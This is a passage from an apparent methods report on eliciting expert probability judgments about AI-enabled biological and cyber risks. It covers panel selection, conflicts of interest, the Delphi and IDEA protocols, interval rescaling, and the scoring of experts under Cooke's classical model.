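Decomposition helps because it replaces one tiny probability with several larger ones, such as 5% or 20%, that experts can think about. But the errors multiply too. An expert whose estimate is 1.5 times the true value at each of three stages ends up with an overall estimate more than three times the true value. Comparisons with more familiar events also help. To estimate the share of people who would attempt such an attack, Righetti looked at rare kinds of violence with better records, including 32 recorded plots against American presidents in about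 400 million person-years, and asked how much rarer the attempt would be. Organisers can also ask for "one in how many?" instead of a percentage with several zeros, and for the ratio between the risk with AI and without it, which an expert may know better than either risk. The method of pooling answers matters a great deal when probabilities are this small, because the simple average of 0.005% and 1% is about 0.5%, and the expert who gave the lower estimate has almost no influence on it.

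## Choosing the experts

The result also depends on which experts the organisers choose. Forecasts of the same risk can differ 200-fold, as they did in the first survey by Parry and colleagues. Panels drawn from the top and bottom of such a range would give a government opposite advice, even if both followed every other rule. Organisers therefore need a written procedure for selecting experts as much as they need one for the questions.

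### Knowledge first, names second

Choosing experts works better when the organisers start with the target questions, rather than a list of well-known people, and write down what someone would have to know to answer each one. For the question about repeating Active Site's trial, they need people who have worked with cells and viruses at the bench, preferably while teaching beginners, and people who test AI models and know what the best ones can do with their filters off. Estimating success outside the laboratory requires people who know the history of weapons programmes, including the failures. Terrorism researchers know most about how often people attempt mass killing, and public health specialists know how outbreaks spread and how quickly health services notice them. Forecasters are practised at turning scattered evidence into a number, even a very small one.

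Anterola and colleagues ask for a similar mix. They want biosecurity specialists to estimate real-world uplift from test scores, biological-weapons experts to judge whether a scenario is realistic, and biodefence practitioners to say how well the barriers at each stage would hold.

Nobody has all of this knowledge. Bench skill takes years to acquire, much of the history of weapons programmes is secret, and what an AI evaluator knows about the leading models goes out of date within months. Even neighbouring fields overlap only partly. About two in five specialists in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey did not claim expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. There may be no real experts on how many people would attempt an attack. Colson and Cooke (2018) note in *Expert Elicitation* that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on behaviour.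 Terrorism researchers can still supply the historical rates, but the panel should expect wide intervals from them.

The organisers can put candidates in the rows of a spreadsheet and the kinds of knowledge they need in the columns. An empty column shows that they still have to find someone with that knowledge. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe a method in which experts estimate privately, discuss and estimate again. They recommend written knowledge criteria, a list of candidates with their specialisms, and a short personal invitation at least three weeks before the first meeting. The organisers can log every contact and reply so that they know whom to telephone after a few days without an answer. Age, publications and recommendations help them find candidates, but the main test for choosing among them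 is whether a person can understand the questions.

Inviting people openly, instead of only through the organisers' contacts, probably does little harm to accuracy. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes an exercise about the Great Barrier Reef with 76 participants. The organisers found them through professional networks, conferences, other participants' recommendations and advertisements. How participants joined made no clear difference to their performance, though only seven came through advertisements.

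The contact log is also useful because refusals can skew a panel. Suppose the organisers invite 30 people, 12 accept, and most of those who decline think the risk is too small to be worth two days of their time. The panel's median will then be too high, and readers of the final report could not tell. Publishing the number of refusals in each field, with the reasons given, at least shows where this may have happened. The organisers should publish the selection criteria before sending the first invitation, so that nobody can accuse them of writing the criteria to fit the people they wanted.

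### Reputation and accuracy

Most advisory bodies choose the most eminent people who agree to serve. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether eminent people give better estimates. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 specialists in fields such as epidemiology, animal health and ecology, ranging from relative novices to people with decades of experience. After brief introductions, participants privately rated, from 0 to 10, how well they expected themselves and each other to do. They then answered five to ten factual questions from their own field, discussed their answers and estimated again.

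The participants agreed closely about who the experts were. Self-ratings and peer ratings had an overall correlation of 0.85 (1 would be perfect agreement), even though some groups had little more than a one-minute introduction to judge by. Peer ratings also rose with years of experience in all six workshops. But peer ratings did not reliably predict accuracy. Their correlations with accuracy ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 before discussion and from −0.12 to 0.47 after it, and none was statistically significant.

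Reputation may still have some value as a predictor of accuracy. The groups were small, and combining the six workshops with a standard formula gives a correlation between reputation and accuracy of just under 0.2 in both rounds, which narrowly misses statistical significance. There were also so few questions that luck made up a good part of each person's score, which hides some of any real relationship. But a correlation of 0.2 means reputation accounts for about 4% of the variation in accuracy. With one slight exception, the group's average after discussion did about as well as the best-regarded member or better.

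Citations are a more objective measure of standing, but they do not do much better. In *On the Performance of Social Network and Likelihood Based Expert Weighting Schemes*, Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang (2008) reanalysed seven expert panels from a European and American study of nuclear accidents. They weighted each expert by how often the other panel members had cited them, and compared the result with equal weights and with weights based on calibration questions. Their main measure was statistical accuracy, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the true answers fit the stated probabilities. By their count, citation weights beat equal weights on four of the seven panels. Weights based on calibration questions beat both on all seven, but the comparison favours them because the same questions were used to set the weights and score the results.

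On the panel about early health effects of radiation, weighting experts by citations scored only 0.002, against 0.09 for equal weights. Cooke and colleagues also tried removing experts whom no colleague on the panel had cited, as an organiser might do before sending invitations. Removing the one such expert on this panel cut the score of the performance-weighted combination from 0.39 to 0.02. An organiser who screened candidates by citations would have left this person out without learning what they could contribute.

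Credentials do not guarantee good probabilities either. Colson and Cooke collected 33 studies with 322 experts, all established in their fields. Only 87 scored above 0.05 for statistical accuracy. Below that usual cut-off, bad luck is an unlikely explanation for a poor match between an expert's probabilities and the true answers. For a study on invasive species in the Great Lakes, researchers found nine experts through the scientific literature and the recommendations of senior colleagues. The best scored 0.45 and the worst about one in a billion.

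The evidence still favors requiring a modest level of relevant knowledge. Burgman and colleagues point out that experts generally estimate facts in their own field better than lay people do. In the Great Barrier Reef study, participants with at least one technical publication were somewhat better calibrated than those with none. Among people who meet the threshold, the organisers should choose for variety and test them to find out who is accurate.

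### People with a stake in the answer

The people who ran the uplift studies know them best. Staff at AI companies have seen tests that the public hasn't, and the researchers who ran a trial know where its participants got stuck. But they also have a stake in the results. A finding of high risk could force a company to add expensive safeguards or delay a release, while a finding of low risk could embarrass a company that has already called its model dangerous. Academic researchers may want new studies to agree with their earlier ones.

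*Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* provides indirect evidence that closeness to a subject shifts people's estimates. Researchers forecasting whether published experiments would replicate put the chance at 75% or higher in 63% of forecasts in their own area and 51% of other forecasts. Their errors were also slightly larger in their own area, though that difference could be due to chance. This evidence is only suggestive, because working in an area is a much weaker tie than running a study or owning shares in a company.

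Excluding everyone with a stake is the easiest policy to defend in public, and when probabilities are very small, one interested person can move the result a long way. If 11 members say 0.1% and the twelfth says 1%, the simple average rises to 0.175%. Excluding study authors also keeps out people who already know the answers to any calibration questions drawn from their own trials. But the field is small, and a rule that covered whole organisations would remove Active Site, Scale AI, Los Alamos, RAND and SecureBio, which had a part in several of the studies. RAND has also published work on both sides of the dispute, so an expert's views can't be inferred from their employer.

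The case for disclosure is that almost everyone has some stake. A biosecurity researcher's funding may depend on the threat looking serious, and a critic of the AI industry may have built a career on that criticism. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes asking about conflicts in the consent form that experts sign. Organisers can do this, publish the answers, and calculate the result with and without the members who declared a conflict. If the result barely changes, the objection to including those members is much weaker. If it changes a lot, the panel has two findings and no rule for choosing between them.

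The remaining option is to call these people as witnesses, who present evidence, answer questions and leave before anyone estimates. Elicitation already separates roles in this way. According to Hanea and Nane, specialists who help write the calibration questions cannot be among the experts who answer them. Witnesses can tell the panel what only they know without adding an estimate to the average. But a persuasive witness influences all 12 members at once, which could matter more than one biased estimate in 12. Calibration questions also don't show whether a witness should be believed.

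Organisers can reduce this danger by hearing witnesses from opposing sides and by collecting a private estimate from each member beforehand. Hemming and colleagues similarly recommend withholding background material until after the first estimates, because people anchor on what they see first. With those precautions, witness seems the best role for current employees of AI companies and for researchers who wrote the conflicting studies. The panel mainly needs facts from them, and other people can do the estimating. Disclosure is enough for weaker ties, such as an old research grant.

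### How many people, and from where

Hemming and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 participants, and cite evidence that adding people beyond six to 12 helps little, partly because experts tend to make similar errors. The studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed used between four and 21 experts. A panel of four is risky. Every way of combining the answers failed for one nuclear panel of that size, and Cooke and colleagues concluded that it was too small.

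A larger panel is more likely to include a statistically accurate expert. If 27% of experts are accurate, as in Colson and Cooke's collection of 33 studies, and the organisers pick at random, a panel of four has roughly a 28% chance of including no accurate expert, and a panel of 12 has about a 2% chance. Real panels do worse than this. About a fifth of the 33 studies had no accurate expert, although the panels averaged nearly ten people, probably because some sets of questions are too hard for everyone.

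A panel of 12 spread over six fields also has only about two people per field, which is few for a question that depends on bench work. Hanea and Nane suggest separate panels for separate sub-disciplines if the budget allows, each with its own calibration questions. The nuclear study did this on a large scale, but AI and biology probably have too few available experts. Even a single panel of 12, with four witnesses and two outside specialists to check the questions, needs 18 people. Anterola and colleagues list small panels and restricted information among the obstacles to good elicitation. They call for a standing network of experts, which does not yet exist on the scale they need. Organisers can widen the pool by looking beyond the usual biosecurity institutes to people who train laboratory technicians or work in vaccine production.

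An international panel also needs members from different countries. American organisations ran all the uplift trials described so far, but equipment prices, the training of science graduates and the rules on buying synthetic DNA vary by country. In the nuclear study, the organisers had to write separate questions about farm animals for European and American experts because farming practices differ. They also aimed to draw half the experts from each side of the Atlantic, but missed that target on some panels. In the Great Barrier Reef study, Australians and participants of other nationalities performed about equally well, as did people from government and universities. The main reasons for balance are therefore that members bring different information and that more governments will accept the result. Members should serve as individuals, and officials who will have to act on the finding are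 better placed as observers.

Security clearances make this balance harder to achieve. One government's clearance rarely gives access to another's files, so a panel that depends on secret evidence tends to draw its members from one country and its close allies. Members with clearance also can't explain their reasons to the others, who must either defer to them or ignore them. A workable compromise is to reserve two or three places for people with clearance and ask them to give estimates before and after they read the secret material. If the government agrees, the organisers can publish how much the estimates changed without revealing why.

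### A panel of twelve

The panel below is meant to answer the target questions about a repeated laboratory trial and the later stages of an attack. No more than four members should come from one country, and at least three should work outside North America and Europe. No member works for an AI company or took part in the studies under review.

| Place | Reason |
|---|---|
| Virologist who runs a research laboratory | Knows how hard the laboratory tasks are for professionals |
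| Instructor who trains laboratory beginners | Knows where novices fail and what help gets them further |
| Scientist from vaccine production | Knows which problems appear only outside a research laboratory |
| Historian of state weapons programmes | Knows why teams with money and staff still failed |
| Former weapons inspector, with clearance | Can compare the archives with what programmes did in practice |
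| Biodefence specialist, with clearance | Can judge how well existing barriers would hold |
| AI evaluator from a public institute | Knows what current models can do with filters off |
| Researcher who studies how people use AI | Can explain why novices often do worse than the model they are using |
| Epidemiologist | Can estimate whether a release would become an epidemic |
| Public health official from a lower-income country | Knows how detection and response differ where resources are short |
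| Terrorism researcher | Knows how rarely people attempt mass killing, and who they are |
| Superforecaster | Has a tested record with probabilities and no position in the field to defend |

Some members will drop out. Hemming and colleagues exclude from the final result anyone who drops out after the first round. In the study by Parry and colleagues, about one person in six did not return for the second survey. At that rate, organisers who want 12 final estimates should start with 14 or 15 people. The extra places should go to a second laboratory instructor and a second AI evaluator, because their knowledge matters most for the question about the trial.

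## Delphi and IDEA: private estimates, feedback and a second round

Once 14 or 15 experts have agreed to take part, the organisers have to decide how much they should talk to each other. Delphi and IDEA are two ways of letting experts learn from each other while each still gives a private answer. If the experts only answered alone and the organisers averaged the numbers, the virologist would never hear what the AI evaluator knows. But a group that has to agree on a figure may just adopt the one given by whoever spoke first or is most senior.

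### How Delphi works

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s while working on questions about nuclear war that no data could answer. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described an early trial about ten years later in *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963). They asked seven experts to estimate, as a Soviet planner would, how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. The experts answered five rounds of questions without meeting as a group, and the researchers passed on facts and considerations that other experts had raised. The first answers ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000, but by the end the highest was about twice the lowest.

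A modern Delphi study usually goes like this:

1. Each expert answers a written questionnaire privately and gives reasons.
2. The organisers send everyone a summary that shows the spread of answers and the reasons, without names.
3. Each expert answers again, and can keep or change the earlier answer.
4. The organisers repeat the last two steps until they reach a stopping rule that they set in advance.

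Anonymity lets a laboratory instructor disagree with a famous virologist, and lets the virologist back down without anyone noticing. Sharing the reasons behind the estimates matters at least as much. An expert can learn something about laboratory work from reading that most beginners lose their first few weeks to avoidable mistakes, whereas a median answer of 10% shows only what the group thinks.

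The elicitation can stop after a fixed number of rounds, when the panel reaches a required level of agreement, or when members stop changing their answers. Requiring agreement is the riskiest of these rules if the panel wants honest probabilities, because a member who disagrees with the majority soon realizes that giving in is the quickest way to finish.

### Agreement or revised estimates

Some Delphi studies set out to produce agreement. Medical bodies use them this way to write treatment guidelines, because doctors need one recommendation. Other studies only collect revised estimates, and the organisers report the remaining spread. A panel on AI and biological weapons needs this second approach, because a government should know if half its experts expect a 5% success rate and the other half expect 40%.

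Experts can come to agree without getting any closer to the truth, so agreement alone doesn't show that an elicitation has succeeded. Suppose five experts estimate a completion rate at 2%, 4%, 10%, 20% and 40%. They see the median, 10%, and each moves halfway towards it. The new estimates are 6%, 7%, 10%, 15% and 25%. The spread has halved, but the median hasn't moved. If the true rate is 30%, the panel has become worse in one respect, because its range of estimates no longer includes 30%. Nobody ever found out whether Dalkey and Helmer's experts converged on a good answer.

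So the case for Delphi has to rest on experiments that use questions with known answers. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed these in 1999 and 2001. In 12 studies, Delphi groups were more accurate than the simple average of estimates from people who had no contact with each other. They were less accurate in two studies and equally accurate in two. Delphi groups were also more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one. But Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured methods.

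These results are encouraging, but they are a count of studies, so they don't show how large the advantage was. Many of the experiments also had students answer general-knowledge questions and gave them only an average or median as feedback, without anyone's reasons. Experts who exchange reasons might gain more from a second round than the students did, or they might gain less, because on a question like biological weapons they have often read the same few papers.

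### A Delphi study of 272 experts on AI risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used Delphi on a much larger scale, recruiting 272 experts from 37 countries to judge 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons. The experts answered online in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. Between rounds they saw charts of everyone's answers and the written comments, all without names, along with an AI-generated summary. The organisers filled in each person's earlier answers in advance, which saved time but also made it easiest to leave an answer unchanged.

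The study combined both kinds of Delphi. Saeri and colleagues looked for agreement on who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it, but not on how severe each risk is. To estimate severity, each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030, and the report gives the averages. The experts did this once assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks.

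For the category that includes biological weapons, Saeri and colleagues' survey found an average probability of catastrophe of 21% if nothing changes and 12% with pragmatic efforts. These figures are much higher than the 0.3% a year, or about 1.5% over five years, that the median expert gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, but the two surveys asked about very different things. Saeri and colleagues' category also covers cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, and nuclear and chemical weapons, and their definition of catastrophe includes a financial loss of more than $100 billion and the collapse of democracy worldwide. The 21% is also an average, while the 0.3% is a median. An advisory panel could not derive a figure for AI-enabled biological attacks from the 21%.

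It also draws on fewer than 272 experts, because people rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 84 claimed the relevant knowledge for this category. Saeri and colleagues point out that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers, and that domain experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. They did not test the experts on questions with known answers, so readers cannot tell from the study whose probabilities deserve trust.

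The scale also had a gap. Losses between $100 million and $10 billion counted as severe and losses above $100 billion as catastrophic, so a $50 billion loss fitted neither level. The organisers introduced the gap when they raised the threshold for catastrophe in response to pilot testing. At least one expert was also still unsure about the baseline after the first round. In a comment on AI systems that work worse for some groups than others, this expert asked whether to measure the harm in absolute terms or against a world without AI.

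Saeri and colleagues' rule for agreement shows why organisers should publish such rules in advance and apply them exactly. Experts counted as agreeing if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and enough answers were on the median itself. The threshold for that second condition is more than 60% in the methods section but more than 50% in the supplement. The rule is also easier to meet when the median is at an end of the scale. A median of 5 requires at least half the answers to be 5, because nothing is higher, whereas a median of 3 can have answers on both sides and far fewer than half at 3. This may partly explain why experts agreed on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones.

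Saeri and colleagues usefully separate two kinds of disagreement. They argue that experts who disagree about who is exposed to a risk mostly disagree about facts, which better evidence could settle, while those who disagree about who should be responsible mostly disagree about values. One participant, for example, compared AI to a knife and blamed the user more than the manufacturer. Another round of estimates won't resolve a disagreement about values, so a panel that wants probabilities should leave such questions out of its questionnaire.

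### IDEA, step by step

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi with two rounds of estimates and a discussion between them. Suppose the panel of 12 uses it to answer the earlier target question about the AI group's completion rate in a repeat of Active Site's trial.

In the **Investigate** step, each member reads the question, asks the organisers about anything unclear, looks for evidence and sends in a private first estimate. The organisers should send every clarification to all members. In the Great Barrier Reef study, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, participants joined a conference call about the procedure and then had two weeks to answer 14 questions about the reef's near future, such as the number of starfish that divers would count.

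**Discuss.** The organisers plot all the estimates on one chart under code names and ask the people with the highest and lowest answers to explain them. Members use the discussion to check whether they have read the question in the same way and to share their evidence. The organisers don't ask anyone to agree. In the reef study, the discussion took ten days by email, and a facilitator collected the comments and sent them round daily.

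Many disagreements are misunderstandings. One participant in the reef study estimated 60 starfish per survey, then corrected this to 0.6 during the discussion. The true figure was 0.14. Two of the 14 questions turned out to be ambiguous, even though the agencies that collect the data had checked the wording. On the panel, the laboratory instructor might say 4% and the AI evaluator 35%, and the discussion might reveal that the evaluator had forgotten that participants would work without guidance. Any difference that remains after correcting this is about the evidence, such as whether newer models still recommend the wrong materials.

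**Estimate.** Everyone answers again in private. Members who have heard nothing convincing should keep their first answers.

**Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second-round answers with a formula, so the members don't have to agree on a final figure. In the reef study they averaged the best estimates, the lower limits and the upper limits separately. If one member says 10% with a range of 3% to 30%, and another says 25% with a range of 5% to 60%, the combined answer is 17.5% with a range of 4% to 45%. The combined answer doesn't show whether the members disagreed or were both unsure, so the organisers should publish the individual answers too. They can also give some members more weight, as Cooke's model does based on test questions.

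### The four-step question

IDEA asks for each number in four steps:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

Asking for the limits first makes people think about how things could turn out unusually badly or well before they settle on a best estimate. The organisers use the fourth step instead of asking for a 90% range because people asked for a 90% range tend to give one that is much too narrow. In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) tested the four steps on 79 specialists in disease and ecology. When rescaled to 80% confidence, the specialists' ranges contained the truth about 68% of the time, which is still overconfident but clearly less so than in most earlier studies.

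Since people choose their own confidence levels, the organisers have to convert the ranges to a common level before they can compare them. They stretch or shrink each arm of the range, meaning the distance from the best estimate to each limit, in proportion to the confidence:

new lower limit = best − (best − lowest) × (target confidence ÷ stated confidence)

new upper limit = best + (highest − best) × (target confidence ÷ stated confidence)

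Suppose a member's best estimate for the trial is 15%, with a range of 5% to 40%, and the member is 60% confident in that range. To turn it into a 90% range, the organisers multiply the distance from the best estimate to each end of the range by 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5. The lower distance grows from 10 points to 15 and the upper from 25 to 37.5, which gives a range of 0% to 52.5%.

That just reaches the physical limit. If the member were only 50% confident, the multiplier would be 1.8 and the lower bound would be −3%, which is impossible for a completion rate. In the reef study, the organisers cut such ranges off at the limit and told participants to change the adjusted range in the second round if it didn't match what they believed. Cutting the range off at 0% is reasonable for a completion rate, since a trial with under 80 people per group could produce that result.

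The formula works badly for very small probabilities. If an expert puts the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.3%, with a range of 0.05% to 1% and 60% confidence, it gives a lower limit below zero. Cutting that limit off at zero would imply that the expert thinks an epidemic might be impossible. Stretching the range on a logarithmic scale avoids this. The expert's lower limit is one-sixth of the best estimate, so the new lower limit is the best estimate divided by 6^1.5, or about 0.02%. The new upper limit is about 1.8%. For percentages that could be anywhere between 0 and 100, the organisers can stretch the odds in the same way. The member who said 15% would then have a range of about 3% to 56%.

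The simple formula also tends to stretch ranges too little. If an expert's beliefs follow a bell curve, going from 60% to 90% confidence takes a multiplier of about 1.95, but the formula uses 1.5. This matters less if the organisers treat the rescaled range as a draft. The reef study's organisers rescaled ranges mainly so that people could compare answers during the discussion, and they found that fancier methods made little difference to the charts. For a published finding, it would be safer to show each member the rescaled range and ask, "Are you really 90% sure of this?"

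### How much the second round helps

The reef study is a good test of IDEA because its questions were about real events, and the organisers later learned the answers to 13 of the 14. They randomly assigned participants to eight groups, and 58 people completed both rounds. They scored accuracy with an error measure that is zero for a perfect answer and cannot exceed about 0.31 on any question.

| | First round | Second round |
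|---|---|---|
| Error of the median individual | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Error of the median group average | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| Truth inside groups' 80% ranges | 69% | 77% |

The second round cut the groups' error by about an eighth. It also brought the share of their ranges that contained the true answer close to the ideal 80% without widening the ranges, though this gain amounts to one extra question out of 13. Averaging the private first answers had already made the groups about a quarter more accurate than the median individual. Most of the benefit therefore came before any discussion, so an organiser who can run only one round still gets a good part of the value.

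Of the 44 people who changed at least one best estimate, 36 became more accurate and eight became less accurate. A typical participant changed only three of 13 best estimates. Individuals' changes brought their estimates closer to the truth about two-thirds of the time, compared with 52% for changes in the groups' averages. The groups still improved overall, presumably because correcting a serious misreading improved accuracy more than a small change in the wrong direction reduced it.

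The reef study had no control group, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the discussion. People might have done better just because they thought about the questions twice. To find out, organisers would need some groups to answer a second time without seeing anyone else's estimates.

Critics of discussion worry that it makes experts less independent, so that 12 experts end up giving what is really one opinion. The reef organisers saw little sign of this, and if anything their participants stuck too closely to their first answers. *Classical Meets Modern in the IDEA Protocol* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2018) examined the same worry using forecasts of geopolitical events. It found that discussion made experts modestly less independent, but that better group accuracy made up for this. Both studies used questions that people could check within months. If nobody will learn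 the answer to a question for decades, a persuasive mistake would go undetected for that long.

News coverage can also influence a panel's estimates, even when members discuss the evidence. During the reef study, the media began to report severe coral bleaching. The bleaching was mostly in the north, but participants typically raised their estimates for a question about reefs in the cooler south. A panel on AI and biology would face the same problem if a company announced a dangerous new model between the two rounds. The organisers could set a cut-off date for evidence, or record any news that came out between rounds and ask members whether it had changed their answers.

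### Nine experts on AI-enabled cyber attacks

The closest example to what the panel would do comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to turn AI test results into estimates of harm, intended for biological weapons as well as cyber attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyber attack. For one of these, nine cybersecurity experts used IDEA, giving two rounds of estimates with a facilitated discussion in between.

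The experts estimated how many attackers there would be, how often each would attack in a year, how likely each stage of an attack was to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack would do. They made these estimates for several levels of AI ability, which the organisers defined by tasks from existing tests. A typical question was how likely a criminal group would be to produce a certain kind of malware if a given coding task were the hardest one its AI could solve more than nine times in ten. The experts answered in the four-step format.

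A biological panel could copy this design by ranking harmless laboratory-planning problems by difficulty and asking experts to estimate the trial's completion rate at each level. Its estimates would then remain somewhat useful when a new model came out. The design is weakest in assuming that test results predict real-world results, as the disagreement between Scale AI's and Active Site's studies suggests.

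Murray and colleagues found that the experts diverged far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no fixed limit. But the finding suggests that a panel on biological weapons should expect to disagree most about how many people would attempt an attack, and should leave more time to discuss that than laboratory success rates. The experts also diverged more as the tasks got harder, so they agreed least about the most capable AI, which is what governments most want to know about. They also differed greatly in how confident they were in their own estimates of uncertainty.

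Questions that rise in difficulty make incoherent answers easy for the organisers to spot. If an expert says that attackers would succeed 40% of the time with a weaker AI and 30% with a stronger one, the drop needs explaining. The expert may have made a typing error, or may think that defenders would have the stronger AI too. A best estimate that lies outside its own range also needs explaining. The reef organisers looked for mistakes such as numbers in the wrong boxes before they sent out feedback, and the organisers of a biological panel should do the same so that members don't spend the discussion debating typing errors.

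Experts may also approve whatever numbers the organisers give them. Murray and colleagues tested this on one of the specialists who reviewed their estimates of the risk without AI. They gave him 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. One reviewer is a very small sample, but the check takes little effort and any panel with prepared background figures could repeat it.

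They ran each expert's full set of estimates through the model and then pooled the results, whereas the reef study averaged each estimate across experts. The order affects the result. Suppose one expert expects 100 attacks with a 10% chance of success, and another expects 1,000 attacks with a 1% chance. Both expect ten successful attacks. Averaging their estimates first gives 550 attacks with a 5.5% chance of success, or about 30 successful attacks, three times what either expert expects. Any panel that splits the path to harm into stages should therefore finish each member's calculation before combining the results.

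Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The nine experts covered only one kind of attack, and language models playing the part of experts produced the estimates for the other eight kinds. The project is more useful as a demonstration that specialists can answer such questions and that their answers show where they disagree.

### Choosing between them

Delphi and IDEA both use private answers, feedback and revision, and an organiser can make a Delphi more like IDEA by adding a discussion. In their usual forms, they differ as follows.

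| | Delphi | IDEA |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion | None directly; experts read each other's reasons | Facilitated, by email, by call or in person |
| Time | Two or more rounds; three months for Saeri and colleagues | Two rounds; five weeks for the reef study, or a two-day workshop |
| Cost | Low per expert, but organisers must summarise every comment | A skilled facilitator, plus travel if people meet |
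| Output | A statement of agreement, or the spread of final answers | A best estimate and range from each expert, and a combined estimate |

IDEA is the better choice for a panel of 12 facing difficult questions that are easy to misunderstand. Its discussion catches misreadings that a written summary might miss, and every answer comes with a range. The remote version is also cheap, since the reef study needed little more than a conference call, email, forms and standard statistics. The main drawback is the time it takes from members. About a quarter of the reef study's participants dropped out after the first round, mostly because they were too busy, and Saeri and colleagues lost about a fifth of theirs over three rounds.

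Delphi makes more sense when there are too many experts for a conversation, or when they can't speak freely in front of each other. A government could use it before the panel meets to ask 200 specialists which stages of an attack they are least sure about and which questions they find unclear. The extra people are unlikely to make the estimates much more accurate. When the reef organisers pooled all 58 participants, the result was no better than a typical group of five to nine produced.

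If the organisers also plan to score members with Cooke's model, they should change IDEA's question format before the first round. The four-step question doesn't specify whether the best estimate is a median, an average or the most likely value, or how the probability outside the range is divided between its two sides. Calculating Cooke's scores requires both. The organisers can get this information by asking for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, but members then can't choose their own confidence level, which is the part of the four-step question that seems to reduce overconfidence.

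## Cooke's classical model: scoring experts and weighting their judgments

At the end of an IDEA exercise, the laboratory instructor may still say 4% and the AI evaluator 35%. A plain average gives both the same weight, even if one usually judges their own uncertainty well and the other is usually far too confident. In the late 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, published a method in which experts answer calibration questions as well as target questions, and those who do better on the calibration questions get more weight. It is called the "classical model" after classical statistics, because it treats each expert's probabilities as a hypothesis and checks how well the true answers fit it.

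### The calibration score

For every question, each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four bins: below the 5th percentile, between the 5th and 50th, between the 50th and 95th, and above the 95th. If the expert's probabilities are right, the true answer has a 5% chance of falling in each outer bin and a 45% chance for each inner one. Over many questions, the shares of true answers in the four bins should therefore be close to p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

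Once the organisers know the answers to the N calibration questions, they count how many fell into each of the expert's bins and divide by N. This gives the observed shares, s. They measure the gap between s and p with

I(s, p) = Σ s × ln(s/p),

where the sum runs over the four bins and an empty bin adds nothing. The result is zero if the shares match exactly, and it grows as they move apart.

Even a perfectly calibrated expert will rarely match p on a handful of questions, so the organisers need to know how big a gap luck alone could produce. If an expert is perfectly calibrated and the questions are independent, 2N × I(s, p) roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose probabilities are known. The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a value at least as large as the expert's. It is a p-value, but a high one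 is good because it means the answers give little reason to doubt the expert's probabilities.

Suppose two panel members answer ten calibration questions. For the first, one answer falls in each outer bin and four in each inner bin, so s = (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1) and

I(s, p) = 0.2 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45) ≈ 0.0444.

Multiplying by 2N, which is 20, gives 0.89, and the chance of a value at least that large is about 0.83. Hanea and Nane point out that this 0.83 is the highest possible score with ten questions, because the expected count in each outer bin is 0.5 and actual counts must be whole numbers.

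The second member's 90% ranges miss the true value six times in ten, three times at each end. With s = (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3), the statistic is 15.0 and the score is about 0.002. The table gives the same calculation for other patterns.

| Answers in each bin, out of ten | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 3.0 | 0.39 |
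| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 1, 9, 0, 0 | 13.9 | 0.003 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

The second-row expert's ranges contained all ten true answers. They may have been much too wide, but ten questions are too few to show it. The fifth-row expert's ranges contained nine of the ten, as 90% ranges should, but the expert still scored very poorly because every true answer was below their median. A panel member who always overestimates how well beginners do in a laboratory would score similarly.

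Small differences between good scores mean very little. Hanea and Nane give an example of two experts with identical ranges who score 0.83 and 0.39. The second scores lower only because their median was exactly right on four questions, and the counting rule happens to put an exact hit in the lower of the two middle bins. The chi-square curve is also a poor approximation with only ten questions. Hanea and Nane advise treating any score above about 0.05 as acceptable. Even this threshold is lenient, since the expert in the fourth row passes it after missing four times in ten, which a perfectly calibrated expert would do only about 1% of the time.

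Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, accepts that ten questions can reveal only large differences between experts, but argues that panels usually contain such differences. In a typical study, the best expert's score is many thousands of times the worst's.

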